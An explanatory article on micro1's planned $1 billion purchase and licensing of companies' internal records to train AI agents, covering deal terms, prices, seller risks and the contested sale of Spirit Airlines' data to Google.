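# micro1's $1 billion plan to buy company data for training AI agents

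## What micro1 announced and what the company does

micro1 is a Californian company that sells training data to frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable AI models. On 9 October 2026 it announced that it would spend $1 billion over the following 12 months on other businesses' operational data: the procedures, emails, chats, customer records and project histories that a company makes in the course of its work. As Constantin reported in *micro1 commits $1bn to buy company data for training AI agents* (2026), the money will go through micro1's Company Data Partnerships programme, and Citi and Hercules Capital are providing the capital.

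The plan covers both buying records outright, as can happen when a bankrupt company sells its archive, and licensing them, which gives micro1 permission to use records that still belong to the company that made them. Businesses in the partnership programme keep ownership of their underlying data, so most of the money will presumably go to licences, though Constantin doesn't say how it will be split.

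micro1 wants the records for training AI agents. A chatbot answers a question. An AI agent carries out a task over many steps, using software tools such as an email client or an accounting system, and picks each step in light of what the last one turned up. One of the main ways to train an agent is reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task, receives a score, and undergoes a small adjustment that makes high-scoring behaviour more likely next time. The model needs somewhere to make its attempts. That place is a training environment, which people in the trade also call an RL environment or a gym: a simulated workplace with data, tools, tasks and a grader, the grader being whatever program, model or person scores the attempt.

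Suppose a supplier bills a company $4,800 for an order that the purchasing system lists at $4,200. In a training environment, the agent gets a mock inbox, a mock accounting system and an instruction to deal with the invoice. It can look up the order, write to the warehouse, pay in full, pay in part or ask a manager. The grader then checks what happened, and might give full marks for holding back the $600 until someone confirms it and none for paying in full. Over thousands of attempts at tasks like this one, the model gets better at the kinds of office work that the environment contains. micro1 builds its environments from company records that it first de-identifies by removing or replacing details that show whom a record is about. It expects the $1 billion to help its environments cover more industries and workflows.

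### What "commits" means here

micro1 used the word "commits" in the title of its own post, and The Next Web, which published Constantin's report, repeated it. In finance the word can have a hard meaning. A lender that has committed $100 million has signed a contract to provide it on agreed conditions. Constantin describes nothing of that kind on micro1's side: no contract that obliges the company to spend the full sum, and no penalty if it spends less.

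It is also unclear to whom micro1 would owe such a duty. The company takes on obligations one deal at a time. According to *Monetize your company's operational data*, micro1's web page for prospective sellers, the two sides agree on a price and sign licensing terms, the seller transfers its data, and micro1 pays only after it has reviewed and accepted the delivery. Until a business has signed, it has no claim on any part of the $1 billion. "Commits" is therefore best read as a stated plan backed by lenders.

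Constantin does not say how much of the money comes from Citi, the large American bank, and how much from Hercules, which lends to growing technology and life-science companies. She also does not say whether micro1 already has the money or can draw on it as deals come in. With a credit line, micro1 could stop borrowing if good records proved scarce, and would then borrow less than the full $1 billion.

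Citi is probably lending more than Hercules, unless the loans total less than $1 billion and micro1 plans to cover the rest from its own sales. This is a rough guess based on Hercules's size. According to *Hercules Adviser Surpassed $2.3 Billion in Investable Capital* (2026), a notice on the trade site HedgeCo.Net, the firm manages about $6.1 billion and has committed more than $28 billion to over 700 companies since it began, an average of around $40 million per company. A loan of several hundred million dollars to one data supplier would be far larger than usual for Hercules.

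The company would struggle to pay for the plan from sales alone. Spending $1 billion in a year works out to about $83 million a month, nearly as much as micro1's revenue for September 2026, which was about $86 million according to figures in Business Today's *Meet Ali Ansari*.

The company had already begun buying data before it announced the plan. In September it told the court handling the bankruptcy of Spirit Airlines, whose records it was trying to buy, that it had completed more than 50 data transactions in the previous 45 days. It did not identify the sellers, the prices or the labs receiving the data, as Shao noted in *Little-known AI startup Micro1 tries to trump Google's bid* (2026). The filing supports the claim that micro1 can close deals quickly, but it doesn't show whether those deals were large enough to approach $1 billion a year.

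### From hiring engineers to buying records

Ali Ansari founded micro1 in 2022, while he was studying computer science and mathematics at the University of California, Berkeley. He was also running a software agency that built websites for small businesses, and had trouble finding engineers. According to Business Today, he built an AI tool to screen and interview candidates, and the company grew out of that tool. Its early products were the AI interviewer and a marketplace for technical workers. micro1 now sells the recruiting software as Zara, an agent that both finds and vets candidates.

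The recruiting business lost its biggest customer, which had brought in 60% of revenue, around early 2024 by Chouhan's account in *From selling his father's shoes on eBay at 12*. A year later, micro1's revenue was still only about $7 million a year.

A request from a data-labelling firm, which pays people to tag, write and correct material for AI training, changed the company. The firm needed hundreds of engineers quickly. Ansari concluded that the AI developers behind such requests had a wider shortage. As their models improved, the developers could no longer rely on untrained workers to spot mistakes and needed specialists to write examples and check answers. micro1 already had a system for finding and testing such people. In early 2025 it moved from recruiting them for others to supplying the training data itself, and about eight months later its revenue was running at more than $100 million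 a year.

A doctor or lawyer reads what a model has produced, marks the errors and writes a better version, and the lab trains on the correction. When the Los Angeles Times profiled Ansari in February in *AI’s latest 20-something billionaire got his start at L.A. garage sales* (2026), micro1 was managing thousands of experts, including coders, professors and financial analysts. Its main competitors were Scale AI, Surge and Mercor. Business Today lists frontier labs, Microsoft, Amazon and the humanoid robot maker 1X among micro1's customers.

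In September 2025 micro1 was also expanding into environments, which Dataconomy's *ai data startup micro1 raises 35 million at a 500 million valuation* (2025) described as virtual workspaces for training agents. That autumn it was collecting data for robots too. The press coverage listed on its website includes an October 2025 Business Insider story about people who earn money by filming themselves folding laundry. Ansari has since offered $50 to $90 an hour to people who annotate videos of robots at work.

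A case from June 2026 falls between hiring experts and buying records. Robby Hogle, a former investment banker, runs a heating and air-conditioning company with 14 employees in Troy, Michigan. As a side job, he had been telling micro1 how well AI models handled financial modelling. The Information reported that micro1 then asked him to try models on his own firm's office tasks, such as processing vendors' invoices, filling out credit applications and running the payroll. Hogle thinks up tedious tasks he would like to automate and ranks the models on speed, efficiency and accuracy, without knowing whose models they are. micro1 is paying him for a manager's opinion about real work, whereas the company records it licenses contain traces of the work itself, left by employees with no thought of training an AI.

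micro1 calls itself a data lab, and it runs three in-house labs, one of them for robotics. Ansari's term for himself is "data broker". The second label suits the new plan rather well, since micro1 will be acquiring records from one set of companies and selling what it makes from them to another.

micro1's valuation has risen very quickly. micro1 (2025) announced that the firm 01A had led its $35 million Series A, the first large round of venture investment, at a valuation of $500 million. A year later the company raised more than $100 million at a valuation of about $4 billion. Báo Mới's *Chàng trai Mỹ gốc Iran sở hữu startup AI 4 tỷ USD* reports that Forbes learned of the deal from two people who knew about it, and that micro1 declined to comment. Chouhan relays a Forbes report of 3 December 2026 that gave a more exact valuation of $4.1 billion, and adds that Ansari owns about 38% of the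 company, a stake worth roughly $1.6 billion on paper.

Two AI labs and two co-founders of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, took part in the 2026 round. Ámbito's *Ali Ansari y Micro1* also mentions investors that already did business with micro1. A customer that invests in its supplier may want to keep the supplier in business and delivering, as well as earn a good return, so the eightfold rise is a weaker guide to micro1's worth than if only outsiders had invested. The round raised roughly a tenth of what micro1 says it will spend on records in a year, which helps explain why the company turned to lenders.

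### Why AI developers want private work records

On its page for sellers, micro1 tells business owners that the data for the next generation of AI "can no longer be found on the public internet". micro1 benefits if owners believe this, because it wants to buy their data.

One argument is about quantity. Developers have already trained successive models on most of the useful text on the open web, and training on the same pages again teaches a model less each time. Adam Bain, an investor, made a version of this argument in a comment accompanying the 2025 funding announcement, saying that models now learn from "net new human data". By this argument, any new material of decent quality would do, whether from a company's files or from a doctor whom micro1 pays by the hour.

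The other argument, which applies to company records in particular, is that public text leaves out how people work through problems. In the disputed invoice example, the web has many guides to matching an invoice against an order. It very rarely has the email in which a warehouse manager remembers agreeing to two extra pallets, the chat in which a clerk complains that nobody wrote this down, or the finance director's decision to pay this once and insist on paperwork in future. Businesses publish manuals and results but not the discussions behind them, partly because those would be embarrassing and partly because no outsider has had much reason to read them. A model trained only on the published material can reproduce the procedure without having learned what people do when it doesn't fit.

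Private records can fill that gap because they are in chronological order. They show what each person knew at the time, what that person did next and, if the files go on long enough, how it turned out. Someone building a training environment can use the same files to fill a mock inbox, find tasks that employees actually had to do, and compare the agent's outcome with the real one.

micro1's stated preferences fit this account. In micro1's *Enterprise Data Partnership*, a recruiting page for the programme, the company asks for businesses with well-defined workflows that employees carry out repeatedly. Repetition gives many versions of one task, including the odd ones. The seller's page favours businesses with several years of records across several systems, and the reason is not hard to find: a single customer complaint may begin in the support software, continue by email and end as a refund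 in the accounts, and anyone who holds just one of the three sees only a fragment. Records from companies that have closed can serve as well, and Báo Mới singles out their emails and their conversations on Slack, the workplace chat service.

Ansari's argument for using real records is "realism". In a post about the Spirit bid, he argued that they let environments and tasks match the conditions in which models will be used, including "the messiness of the real world". An expert who invents a task tends to supply the information needed to solve it and little else. In an office, that information may be in a thread about something different, or two documents may disagree. An agent trained only on invented tasks could score well and then fail when it works with a customer's files.

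That argument is plausible, but he has records to sell. Google's bid for Spirit's records is better evidence that the labs share his view. Google offered $10 million before micro1 made its bid, and Google's lawyers told the privacy ombudsman that it would use the de-identified data to train AI models. Mercor, micro1's competitor, had bid $7.5 million. The offers show that a frontier lab and two of the industry's suppliers expected an airline's old files to be worth millions of dollars as training material, though none of them had yet trained an agent on those files.

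## What companies sell, how a deal is made and what it pays

The companies micro1 is mainly courting are much smaller than an airline, and their records are ordinary office paperwork. In September 2026 micro1 listed the records it wanted on its page for sellers. The table describes these records for an imaginary company that repairs lifts in office buildings.

| Record | What it might show about the work |
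|---|---|
| Written procedures | The steps a dispatcher should follow when someone reports a stuck lift |
| Knowledge base | A mechanic's note that one make of door sensor fails in damp weather |
| Customer records | A hotel threatened to leave after two breakdowns, and stayed once the account manager cut its bill |
| Project histories | A six-week motor replacement took eleven weeks because a part came late |
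| Quality checks | A supervisor sent back an inspection report with her reasons, and the mechanic corrected it |
| Decisions | The operations manager compared repairing a motor with replacing it, and chose the repair |
| Staff feedback on AI output | A clerk noticed that an AI-written quote left out the call-out fee |

Most of these records show how work was actually done, though written procedures describe how it should be done. Quality checks are especially useful for training because they record a competent person's judgement of a piece of work, which is the same kind of judgement a grader has to make.

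Businesses don't file their decisions in one place, however, so anyone who wants to know why the operations manager repaired the motor has to find the chat or email in which she debated it. This is probably why micro1 wants messages so much. Its revenue chief, William Almeida, told Business Insider that if a company won't sell its Slack, customer or email records, the rest of its data is worth less, according to *Don't Forget, You Have No Privacy at Work*. micro1 usually tries to license all of a company's data so that a model can reproduce an employee's work, according to Inc. Russia, which cited the same Business Insider article.

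Two sellers have described what they handed over. VanHack, a recruitment company, gave micro1 its Google files, Slack messages, customer records and pages on Confluence, a tool for shared documentation. The marketing agency MyPortal Marketing sold only design files from Figma and Canva and checklists from the project-planning tool Monday.com. So a company can apparently sell just part of its records, though it may be paid less.

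Some of micro1's deals don't involve old files. It places unfinished AI agents with companies and collects comments on how well they work. By late November 2026, it was also offering companies $1 million to $2 million a year to license the logs of their own agents. These logs, which AI developers call trajectories, record each step an agent took on a task. If a company has no agents, micro1 will build some and put them to work in the company's systems within about two months. These deals could bring in money year after year because working agents produce new logs every day, whereas an archive is delivered only once.

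### From application to payment

micro1 asks for at least 30 full-time employees, several years of records and documents mainly in English. American companies come first, and demand is also strong for British and Canadian ones. There is no minimum number of files. Even so, small companies rarely qualify because they don't produce enough material, as Small (2026), in *Don't Delete Your Old Slack*, reported from a New York Post article.

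On its recruiting pages, micro1 sets a narrower range of 30 to 200 employees. It gives no reason for the upper limit, which doesn't appear on the main page for sellers. A company of that size is large enough to have departments that write to each other, and usually small enough that one or two owners can agree to a sale quickly.

A company applies by filling out a short form, starting with how long it has been in business and where it is headquartered. micro1 reviews the answers. An AI then interviews referred companies to help micro1 judge whether they and their data are suitable.

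If the company still looks promising, micro1 asks for more information and holds what it calls a "discovery call" about what data the company has and what it needs kept private. micro1 then picks the datasets it could license and makes an offer. The contract sets out which records the deal covers and how micro1 may handle them.

The seller then transfers its records through a software connection or another approved route. micro1 has 30 days to check and approve them, then asks for an invoice, which it promises to pay within another 30 days. A seller may wait about two months for its money, and for the first month micro1 holds records it hasn't yet accepted. micro1 doesn't say on its page what happens to records it rejects, so a careful seller would want the contract to cover that.

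micro1 also expects the seller's staff to join discussions about how their company's workflows operate and to help represent them accurately. That is sensible, since a stranger reading the lift company's chats wouldn't know that "the old lady on Fifth" refers to a motor.

Anyone who introduces a suitable company to micro1 can earn a referral reward, which varies in size. They earn it only once the company reaches certain revenue milestones with micro1, so they have a reason to look for companies that are likely to sign.

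In September micro1 advertised three levels of pay: more than $100,000 for a company that qualified, more than $500,000 for large datasets or continuing participation by several departments, and more than $1 million for "highly unique, proprietary" data. By late November it had changed the levels to $100,000–$500,000, $500,000–$3 million and more than $3 million. Within each level, the price depends on the amount and quality of the data, the complexity of the work and how unusual the knowledge is.

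These are advertised rates, and there is little public evidence of what micro1 has paid. VanHack's chief executive, Ilya Brotzky, said micro1's offer was so generous that he first thought it was a joke, according to Inc. Russia. Neither he nor the head of MyPortal Marketing disclosed the sum.

### What the seller keeps and what it cannot take back

micro1 tells businesses that they "retain ownership of their underlying data", so a seller that grants a licence otherwise carries on as before. The lift company can still look up its repairs and correct its customer files. If the licence is non-exclusive, it can also license the same records to Mercor the following month.

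An exclusive licence would rule that out. The lift company would still own its records, but it would have promised not to let other buyers use them. micro1 doesn't say on its page which kind of licence it wants. The kind of licence affects the price, since offers in this market depend partly on exclusivity, according to IBTimes UK's *Companies Are Selling Employees' Private Slack Messages and Emails to Train AI*. An owner comparing two offers needs to know whether accepting one would prevent accepting the other.

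The word "underlying" clearly covers the original emails and files, but it may not cover material that micro1 or a lab makes from them, such as a rewritten set of messages or a simulated office. The seller probably has no rights in that material unless the contract grants them.

micro1 promises to delete data on request or at the end of an engagement, according to the agreed terms. That promise covers the records and leaves out any model that a lab has already trained with their help. A model consists of billions of numbers, and training shifts many of them slightly, over and over. What the model learned from the lift company ends up mixed with what it learned from everyone else, and there is no separate part to remove. The surest remedy would be to go back to a copy of the model from before the training and repeat the work without those records. For a frontier model, that could cost vastly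 more than the records did.

Language models can also memorise passages of their training text word for word, and other people can extract those passages with the right prompts. Researchers at OpenAI and Google showed this in a 2020 study cited in Clubic's *Des startups en faillite vendent leurs emails et messages Slack*. This is a bigger concern when a lab trains a model to predict the text of the records. Reinforcement learning mostly adjusts what the model does, so the model is more likely to retain the company's way of handling a late part than the email about it. That method may be more valuable to the owner of the lift company than the email.

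If the contract allows it, a seller that changes its mind may be able to stop further use of its records, but it can't expect to remove the skills of an agent already trained on them.

### How many deals $1 billion would take

With $1 billion, micro1 could pay for 10,000 deals at $100,000 each or 1,000 at $1 million each. It reported about 50 deals in 45 days to the Spirit court, a pace of about 400 a year. To spend $1 billion in a year at that pace, it would have to pay an average of about $2.5 million per deal.

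micro1 says it pays between $100,000 and $2 million for a mid-sized business's data, according to Inc. Russia. Even if all 400 sellers received $2 million each, micro1 would spend only $800 million. To spend the planned $1 billion, it will have to sign more companies, larger ones, or both.

If the average deal were $500,000, the boundary between micro1's lowest and middle levels of pay, the plan would take 2,000 deals, or five to six a day including weekends. In the period micro1 described to the court, it was closing just over one a day. That was before it announced the new money, so the pace may well have risen since. But micro1 described that period while trying to persuade the court that it could complete a purchase quickly.

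micro1 seems to have plenty of applicants. Small reports Ansari's claim that about 200 businesses a day sign up to explore a sale. At that rate, 73,000 would sign up in a year, and fewer than 3% of them would need to reach a contract to make 2,000 deals. Finding the businesses with good records, agreeing terms with them and checking what they send will be harder than attracting applicants.

A few big purchases would reduce the number of deals micro1 needs to reach $1 billion. Its $12.5 million offer for Spirit's records was worth as much as 125 deals at the lowest rate of $100,000. Agent logs could also help, since 100 companies selling theirs for $1.5 million a year each would account for $150 million a year.

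On its recruiting pages, micro1 lists more than 100 partner companies and more than $200 million "generated for partners", or about $2 million per company, which is not far below the average it needs. The $200 million is weak evidence of what micro1 pays for records, because it may include other kinds of partner or payment. The pages also list more than 100 countries, which is odd for a programme that puts American businesses first.

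If micro1 takes the full 60 days to approve and pay for each delivery, records must arrive by about the middle of August 2027 to be paid for within the 12-month window. It could still count deals for later deliveries as money promised.

micro1 plans to spend $1 billion on company data. By comparison, the data broker Protege expects at least $100 million in transactions this year, up from $30 million last year, according to Financial News' *Is My Messenger Chat Training AI?* (2026).

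### Prices elsewhere

Completed sales with known prices have mostly brought in far less than micro1 advertises. Many of them involve SimpleClosure, which helps failed start-ups shut down and now sells their code and office records for them. By April 2026 it had arranged nearly 100 sales in a year and recovered just over $1 million for the founders, an average of a little over $10,000 per sale, according to Futurism's *Your Former Employer Is Selling Your Slacks and Emails to Train AI*. Jacobs reports in *Slack chats and internal data from failed startups* that payouts ranged from $10,000 to $100,000 per company. If both accounts are right, nearly all the sellers got close to the minimum.

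Prices appear to have risen since then. By October, SimpleClosure's sales platform had handled more than 150 deals and expected to return over $10 million to start-ups by the end of the year, according to *MIT Technology Review Reports Rise of Startup Data Sales to AI Labs* (2026). That would average about $67,000 each over 150 deals, although the total is a forecast and more deals will presumably have closed by then. One seller, Keelan Miskell, received about $25,000 for his cryptocurrency start-up's code and was still waiting for probably around $15,000 more for its Slack messages and other office files.

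Older and larger archives can bring in more. Clubic reports that the former chief executive of cielo24, a video captioning company, said she received hundreds of thousands of dollars for 13 years of internal data. Code alone sells for less. According to Shao, Turing, which supplies AI developers with experts and training data, bought the code of five to ten failed start-ups and paid tens of thousands of dollars on average.

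Offers that never became sales are weaker evidence of price than completed sales, because a buyer can lower its offer or withdraw once it has seen the records. Warmly, a start-up that agreed in June to join the software company HubSpot, received four offers of up to $300,000 for its code and staff messages. Its chief executive turned them all down, Financial News reports.

The widely repeated figure of $150,000 for a heating and air-conditioning firm comes from the newsletter article *Why Data Labeling Startups Are Paying HVAC Companies $150,000 For Data*. It is what Robby Hogle, the Michigan owner who tests AI models on his own office tasks, expected to earn from his opinions if all went well, not a price for his firm's records. micro1 pays him $1,000 for each task, and he hoped to finish 150 to 200 of them in a quarter. He thinks the work will last only three to nine months. With 14 employees,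 his firm would be too small for the programme that licenses records.

Part of the gap between SimpleClosure's prices and micro1's must come from differences between the sellers. A start-up that failed after two years with a handful of employees has far less data to sell than a business with 100 employees and ten years of customer files. Sunset, another firm that closes start-ups, values an archive by the number of employees, the years in operation, the amount of data and how the team used its software, according to VirasoroVirtual's *Las startups que cierran venden sus datos a laboratorios de IA* (2026). Sunset also pays more for health and financial records and for histories that link up across several systems.

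The price also depends on what the data contains. Nick Heiner, who runs the work on training environments at Surge AI, looks for disagreements and difficult choices. He says one company's Slack history can be worth more than another company's Slack, email and calendars together. He also says buyers quote widely different prices for the same sort of material because each is guessing how many useful training tasks it will yield. They can't check those guesses until someone has built the tasks. At $1,000 per task, a buyer that expects 200 tasks from an archive can offer $200,000, while one that expects 20 can offer only $20,000.

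All this makes a market price hard to determine. micro1's rates are believable for an established business with rich records, and cielo24's sale gives them some support. There is much less evidence for an average of $2.5 million.

### Is it worth selling?

The deals appeal to businesses because the records already exist and were earning nothing. Brendan Mahony, Sunset's chief executive, compares them to wood shavings that everyone had thought worthless. Ansari expects data licensing to become as common a source of revenue as advertising.

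The money helps the companies micro1 wants to buy from, but it seldom changes their finances much. A payment of $500,000 to a business with 100 employees comes to $5,000 per employee, roughly a month's pay for many American office workers. The business gets the money only once unless it keeps supplying new material.

Owners are also under some pressure to sell quickly. Almeida tells them that the first sellers are getting a premium that later ones won't, Inc. Russia reports, and some brokers give businesses only 48 hours to accept an offer. Ryan Lock, co-founder of the data broker Polyshares, compares such offers to those of early oil prospectors, who bought land from farmers unaware of what lay beneath it. Almeida wants records for micro1, however, and Lock benefits if owners distrust the first offer from someone else. Almeida could be right that prices will fall as more archives come onto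 the market. But when buyers disagree as widely as Heiner describes, a second quote could easily be worth more than an early-seller premium, and 48 hours leaves little time to get one or to find out whether the company has the legal right to sell.

The main commercial risk is that a company helps to train its own competition. If an accounting practice with 40 employees licenses its emails, working papers and review notes, a lab could use them, along with those of other practices, to train an agent that anyone can hire. Some of the practice's clients may then decide that they need fewer hours from their accountants. The businesses with the most to lose may well receive the best offers. Realtid's *AI-bolag vill ha dina jobbmejl* reports that legal and accounting records are in particular demand because buyers see so much potential for automating the work.

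micro1 has an answer to this. micro1 tells prospective partners that it doesn't aim "to replicate businesses, products, customers, or competitive advantages", and that it only wants to train and test AI systems in realistic business settings. There is no obvious reason to doubt that. micro1 has little to gain from opening a lift-repair company.

Even if micro1 does not want to copy a business, it can still supply what a lab needs to automate the jobs inside it. This is less of a threat to the lift company, because someone still has to turn up with tools. Clients of an accounting practice pay for the office work, so an agent that can reproduce the employees' work comes close to reproducing the business. micro1's assurance also covers only its own aims, so a seller still doesn't know what the labs will do with the resulting agents. micro1 pays its highest rates for "highly unique, proprietary"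 data, which is the data most likely to contain a competitive advantage.

VanHack sold records to micro1, which also sells recruiting software. Nothing suggests that micro1 has used them to improve Zara, its hiring agent. But micro1 invites recruitment firms to take part, and a recruiter would do well to ask for a clause that forbids using its data this way.

AI labs have also moved into their partners' markets before. Rieger recounts in *Does Anthropic want to eat your business?* that Figma, which makes design software, had worked with Anthropic on AI tools and was reportedly surprised when Anthropic launched a design product. She points out that the investors and executives who have emphasized this story most have interests in Anthropic's competitors. The story also doesn't show that Anthropic learned anything from Figma's private records.

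Refusing to sell may not protect a business much. If ten similar accounting practices license their records, a lab can probably train a decent accounting agent without the eleventh, which would then face the same competition without having been paid. This argument is strongest for routine work that every practice does similarly, and weaker for a method that only one practice has, since a lab can't get that from anyone else.

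A business could try to sell its routine records and keep back the rest, such as discussions of how it sets prices or wins clients. But those discussions tend to be in the emails and chats that Almeida says he most wants, so the company would have to accept a lower price or pay someone to sort through years of messages. A start-up that is closing down has no future business to protect, which may be one reason so many founders have settled for around $10,000.

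## Who may sell a company's records: the law and the Spirit Airlines sale

A company can sell its records only if it has the right to do so. Those records are full of other people's information, such as a customer's complaint, a supplier's prices or an employee's sick note, and some of those people have legal rights over it. Buyers and sellers rarely reveal how they handle those rights. The sale of Spirit Airlines' records is an exception, because a bankruptcy court had to approve it and the contract is public. Spirit was a low-cost American airline that filed for bankruptcy in August 2025 and stopped flying on 2 May 2026. micro1 tried to buy the records but lost to Google.

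### What Spirit put up for sale

Spirit attached a long schedule of its data to the sale agreement, and PPC Land (2026), a news site for marketers, went through it row by row. The package included about 100 million emails from 80,000 accounts and 500 million items from Teams, Microsoft's workplace chat service. It also included nearly 38 million documents and other files, and about 30 million lines of source code with programmers' comments on one another's changes. The personnel files covered 175,658 employees, some as far back as 1986. The package also contained legal memos, litigation files and marked-up contract drafts.

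Airways, an aviation magazine, pointed out that the package also connected employees' conversations with records of what the airline did. For example, an AI developer might be able to follow a flight cancelled after a storm through the crew schedule, the messages about it and the rebooking.

Spirit withheld its main customer files from the sale: 97.5 million customer profiles, the accounts of 50.2 million loyalty-programme members, and customers' recorded calls and complaints. Several news outlets wrongly reported that some of this data was for sale. Anews' *AI firms set sights on data from bankrupt companies* (2026) included 97.5 million passenger records, and IO+'s *Google buys bankrupt Spirit data to train AI* (2026) added 30 million recorded customer calls. Even after the judge had approved the sale, Scripps News' *Google gets approval to buy Spirit Airlines data for AI training* still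 listed frequent-flyer information as part of it. The outlets may have misread Spirit's schedule, which listed the withheld data alongside the data for sale and marked each row "Included" or "Not Included".

In August, though, the package still contained 190 million passenger booking records, along with refunds and onboard purchases, all to be delivered without identities. In September Google offered to take less of this data. By November Spirit had removed the booking, refund, in-flight purchase and wifi systems, according to Novaknown's *Spirit Email Messages Auctioned to Google for AI Training* (2026). Spirit was also trying to sell its customer list separately, and its agreement with Google let it offer that list, including each traveller's yearly spending, to hotel and travel companies.

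A later court filing put the number of staff messages much higher, at about 1.9 billion emails from 91,000 accounts and 664 million Teams items. Infobae's *Google comprará datos de una aerolínea en liquidación para entrenar IA* (2026) reported these figures from a summary by the travel site Skift. The price stayed at $10 million. The later figure may be larger because it counts every recipient's copy of the same email.

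### An auction that turned on who would remove the names

Google opened with an offer of $5 million. Mercor offered the same amount if an outside firm removed the identities, or $7 million if Mercor could do it with its own tools. After more bidding, Mercor raised its offer to $10 million, again on condition that it did the work itself. Google also offered $10 million but left the work to an outside firm, and on 14 August Spirit chose Google. Mercor became the backup bidder at $7.5 million.

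The two bidders had offered the same price, so the choice between them depended on how the data would be de-identified. *Google's Spirit Data Deal Raises $10MN Question* (Willing, 2026) reports that Dylan Friesner, an investment banker who worked on the sale for Spirit, had told the court that "noneconomic factors" might decide the outcome. The most important was a documented and acceptable way of removing identities. Under Mercor's plan, the company that wanted to use the data would also have decided when it was adequately de-identified.

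The anonymisation in Google's plan was only partly independent. The Next Web's *Google picked and paid for the firm anonymising the Spirit Airlines data* pointed out that Google could designate the outside firm, would pay it, and could comment on the process. The contract required the firm to keep related records linked, so if a clerk's name appeared in an email and on a time card, the same stand-in would replace it both times. That makes the data more useful for training, but it also makes the clerk easier to identify.

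micro1 came in after the auction. By early September it had offered $12.5 million in cash, 25% more than Google, with several privacy promises that Shao described. It would leave out sensitive employment material, keep the records in the United States and destroy the raw employment records after processing them. It would also pay for the de-identification and for an independent reviewer, who would check a 1% sample before micro1 passed anything on. Only AI labs that it named, and that had signed confidentiality agreements, would receive the data, though it didn't name them in the filing. Google's August agreement allowed it to pass the cleaned data to anyone who accepted the same ban on identifying people.

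micro1 appears to have offered more money than Google and, in some respects, better protection. The news reports of the judge's approval don't explain why it lost. Novaknown says Google kept the deal because the auction had already closed, but gives no source.

That explanation is plausible. An American bankruptcy judge can reopen an auction before approving the sale, but judges are usually reluctant to do so for a moderately higher price. If late offers regularly won, bidders would have less reason to make their best offer at the auction. Reopening would also have delayed the sale. Lucy Thomson, the privacy ombudsman in the case, told the court she would need more time to investigate micro1 if it became a candidate, and a bankrupt company keeps paying lawyers while it waits.

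micro1's offer may also have had the same weakness as Mercor's. Its promise to destroy raw employment records suggests that it expected to hold them first. And it planned to supply the data to other companies, whereas Google wanted it for its own products and models. Spirit had already shown that it cared about such things when it turned down Mercor's $10 million.

### What the unions won

The Association of Flight Attendants-CWA, the union for Spirit's cabin crew, found the planned sale "buried" in the bankruptcy filings, according to CWA District 2-13's *AFA-CWA Raises Alarm Over Personal Data Auction*. The union objected in August, mainly because the contract was written to protect customers while most of the sensitive material was about employees. It asked the court to keep all information about flight attendants out of the sale. Hong (2026) noted in *‘Adding insult to injury’* that the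 union didn't try to stop Spirit from selling data altogether.

Unions of pilots, mechanics and other airline workers joined in September. The pilots argued that some safety records should stay confidential even with names removed. To encourage crews to report their own mistakes, airlines promise to keep the reports private. A pilot who expects a report to end up at a technology company may not write one.

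Thomson recommended on 5 October that the judge approve the sale without passengers' personal information. *Spirit's Data Sale To Google Protects Consumers, Court Told* (Konnath, 2026) reports that she found Spirit and Google had taken "consequential steps" to protect consumers. Three days later, more than 120 members of Congress, led by Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Steven Horsford, asked Google to leave out employee information as far as possible. Google replied that it wasn't looking to buy anyone's personal information and that an outside firm would remove any the sale didn't exclude, according to The Straits Times' *Lawmakers raise alarm at Google plan to acquire Spirit Airlines data*.

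The court kept postponing the hearing, which gave the two sides time to negotiate. On 9 November the flight attendants' union withdrew its objection, and the other unions dropped theirs. In return, Google agreed to do without employees' medical files, drug and alcohol tests, disciplinary records, identity documents and data from safety programmes. Infobae, again citing Skift, also lists payroll, biometric data and union grievances.

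The process for removing identities from the data also changed. Tonic AI, an outside company, will do this under ISO 27559, an international standard that the union considers stricter than the American one Spirit had planned to use. An independent assessor, chosen in consultation with the unions, will then review the result. Google must keep the data confidential, process it in a secure environment and not try to identify anyone, according to Shepardson in *Google agrees to addition privacy protections in Spirit Airlines data sale*.

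These are real gains, but Google still gets the emails and chats, which are probably what it wanted most. Those messages can contain the same information as the excluded files. For instance, Spirit may hold back a mechanic's medical record but still sell the email in which his supervisor explains why he will be away for six weeks. Tonic AI has to find that email among more than a billion others.

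Google can also withdraw from the deal if the cleaning removes more than 8% of the data, Infobae reports, citing Wired. Heavy cleaning could cost Spirit the $10 million, so it has a financial reason to prefer light cleaning. The independent assessor is some protection against cleaning that is too light.

Judge Sean Lane approved the sale from the bench on 17 November. He found that the procedures for preparing the data complied with the applicable data-protection laws (Smalley, 2026, *Judge signs off on sale of Spirit Airlines' data to Google*). That finding covers only the plan, which Tonic AI could still carry out badly. Because the unions withdrew, he didn't have to decide whether employees can block such a sale, so a bankrupt company that copies Spirit's terms can't cite the ruling on that question.

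### Why the ombudsman looked at customers

Thomson's review covered passengers but not employees, according to Novaknown. This follows from how Congress wrote the law. In 2000 the online toy shop Toysmart tried to sell its customer list after promising never to share customers' details. Congress responded in 2005 with two rules, now in sections 332 and 363(b)(1) of the US Bankruptcy Code.

Section 363(b)(1) lets a bankrupt company sell property outside its normal business after notice and a hearing. If the company had a privacy policy against passing personal information to outsiders when the bankruptcy began, it may sell that information in a way that is consistent with the policy. Any other sale of the information needs an ombudsman's involvement and a judge's approval. The judge must consider the circumstances of the sale and find that nobody has shown it would break another law.

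Under Section 332, the United States Trustee, a Justice Department official who oversees bankruptcies, appoints an independent person as ombudsman at least seven days before the hearing. The ombudsman cannot stop a sale but can advise the judge on the company's privacy policy, what customers stand to lose or gain, and how the parties could reduce the harm.

Employees fall outside these rules because the Code defines personal information as details that people gave the company to get a product or service for personal, family or household use. If a flight attendant booked a holiday on Spirit, the rules would cover the address she typed into the booking form but not the same address in her personnel file.

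Even for customers, ombudsmen are fairly rare. The legal scholar Christopher Bradley points out that the law requires one in only some bankruptcies. His separate study of ombudsmen's reports from 2005 to 2020 drew on 141 court dockets, or roughly nine a year.

Spirit's employees got a hearing because a general rule lets interested parties object to a sale, and because their unions had lawyers who read the filings. Without the unions and their lawyers, the sale might well have gone through in August with no special protection for staff.

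### When a working company licenses its records

Most of micro1's partners are still in business. Mercor, which also licenses data from working companies, described its Spirit bid as "that same process applied to a bankruptcy estate", according to ITPro's *Google just spent $10 million in an auction for Spirit Airlines data*. That may be true for the buyer, but for everyone whose information is in the files, a private licence is quite different from a bankruptcy sale.

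| | Spirit's bankruptcy sale | A private licence to micro1 |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to agree | Spirit, Google and a judge | The company and micro1 |
| Who checks customers' privacy | A court-appointed ombudsman | The company and micro1 |
| Who removes identities | Tonic AI | micro1 |
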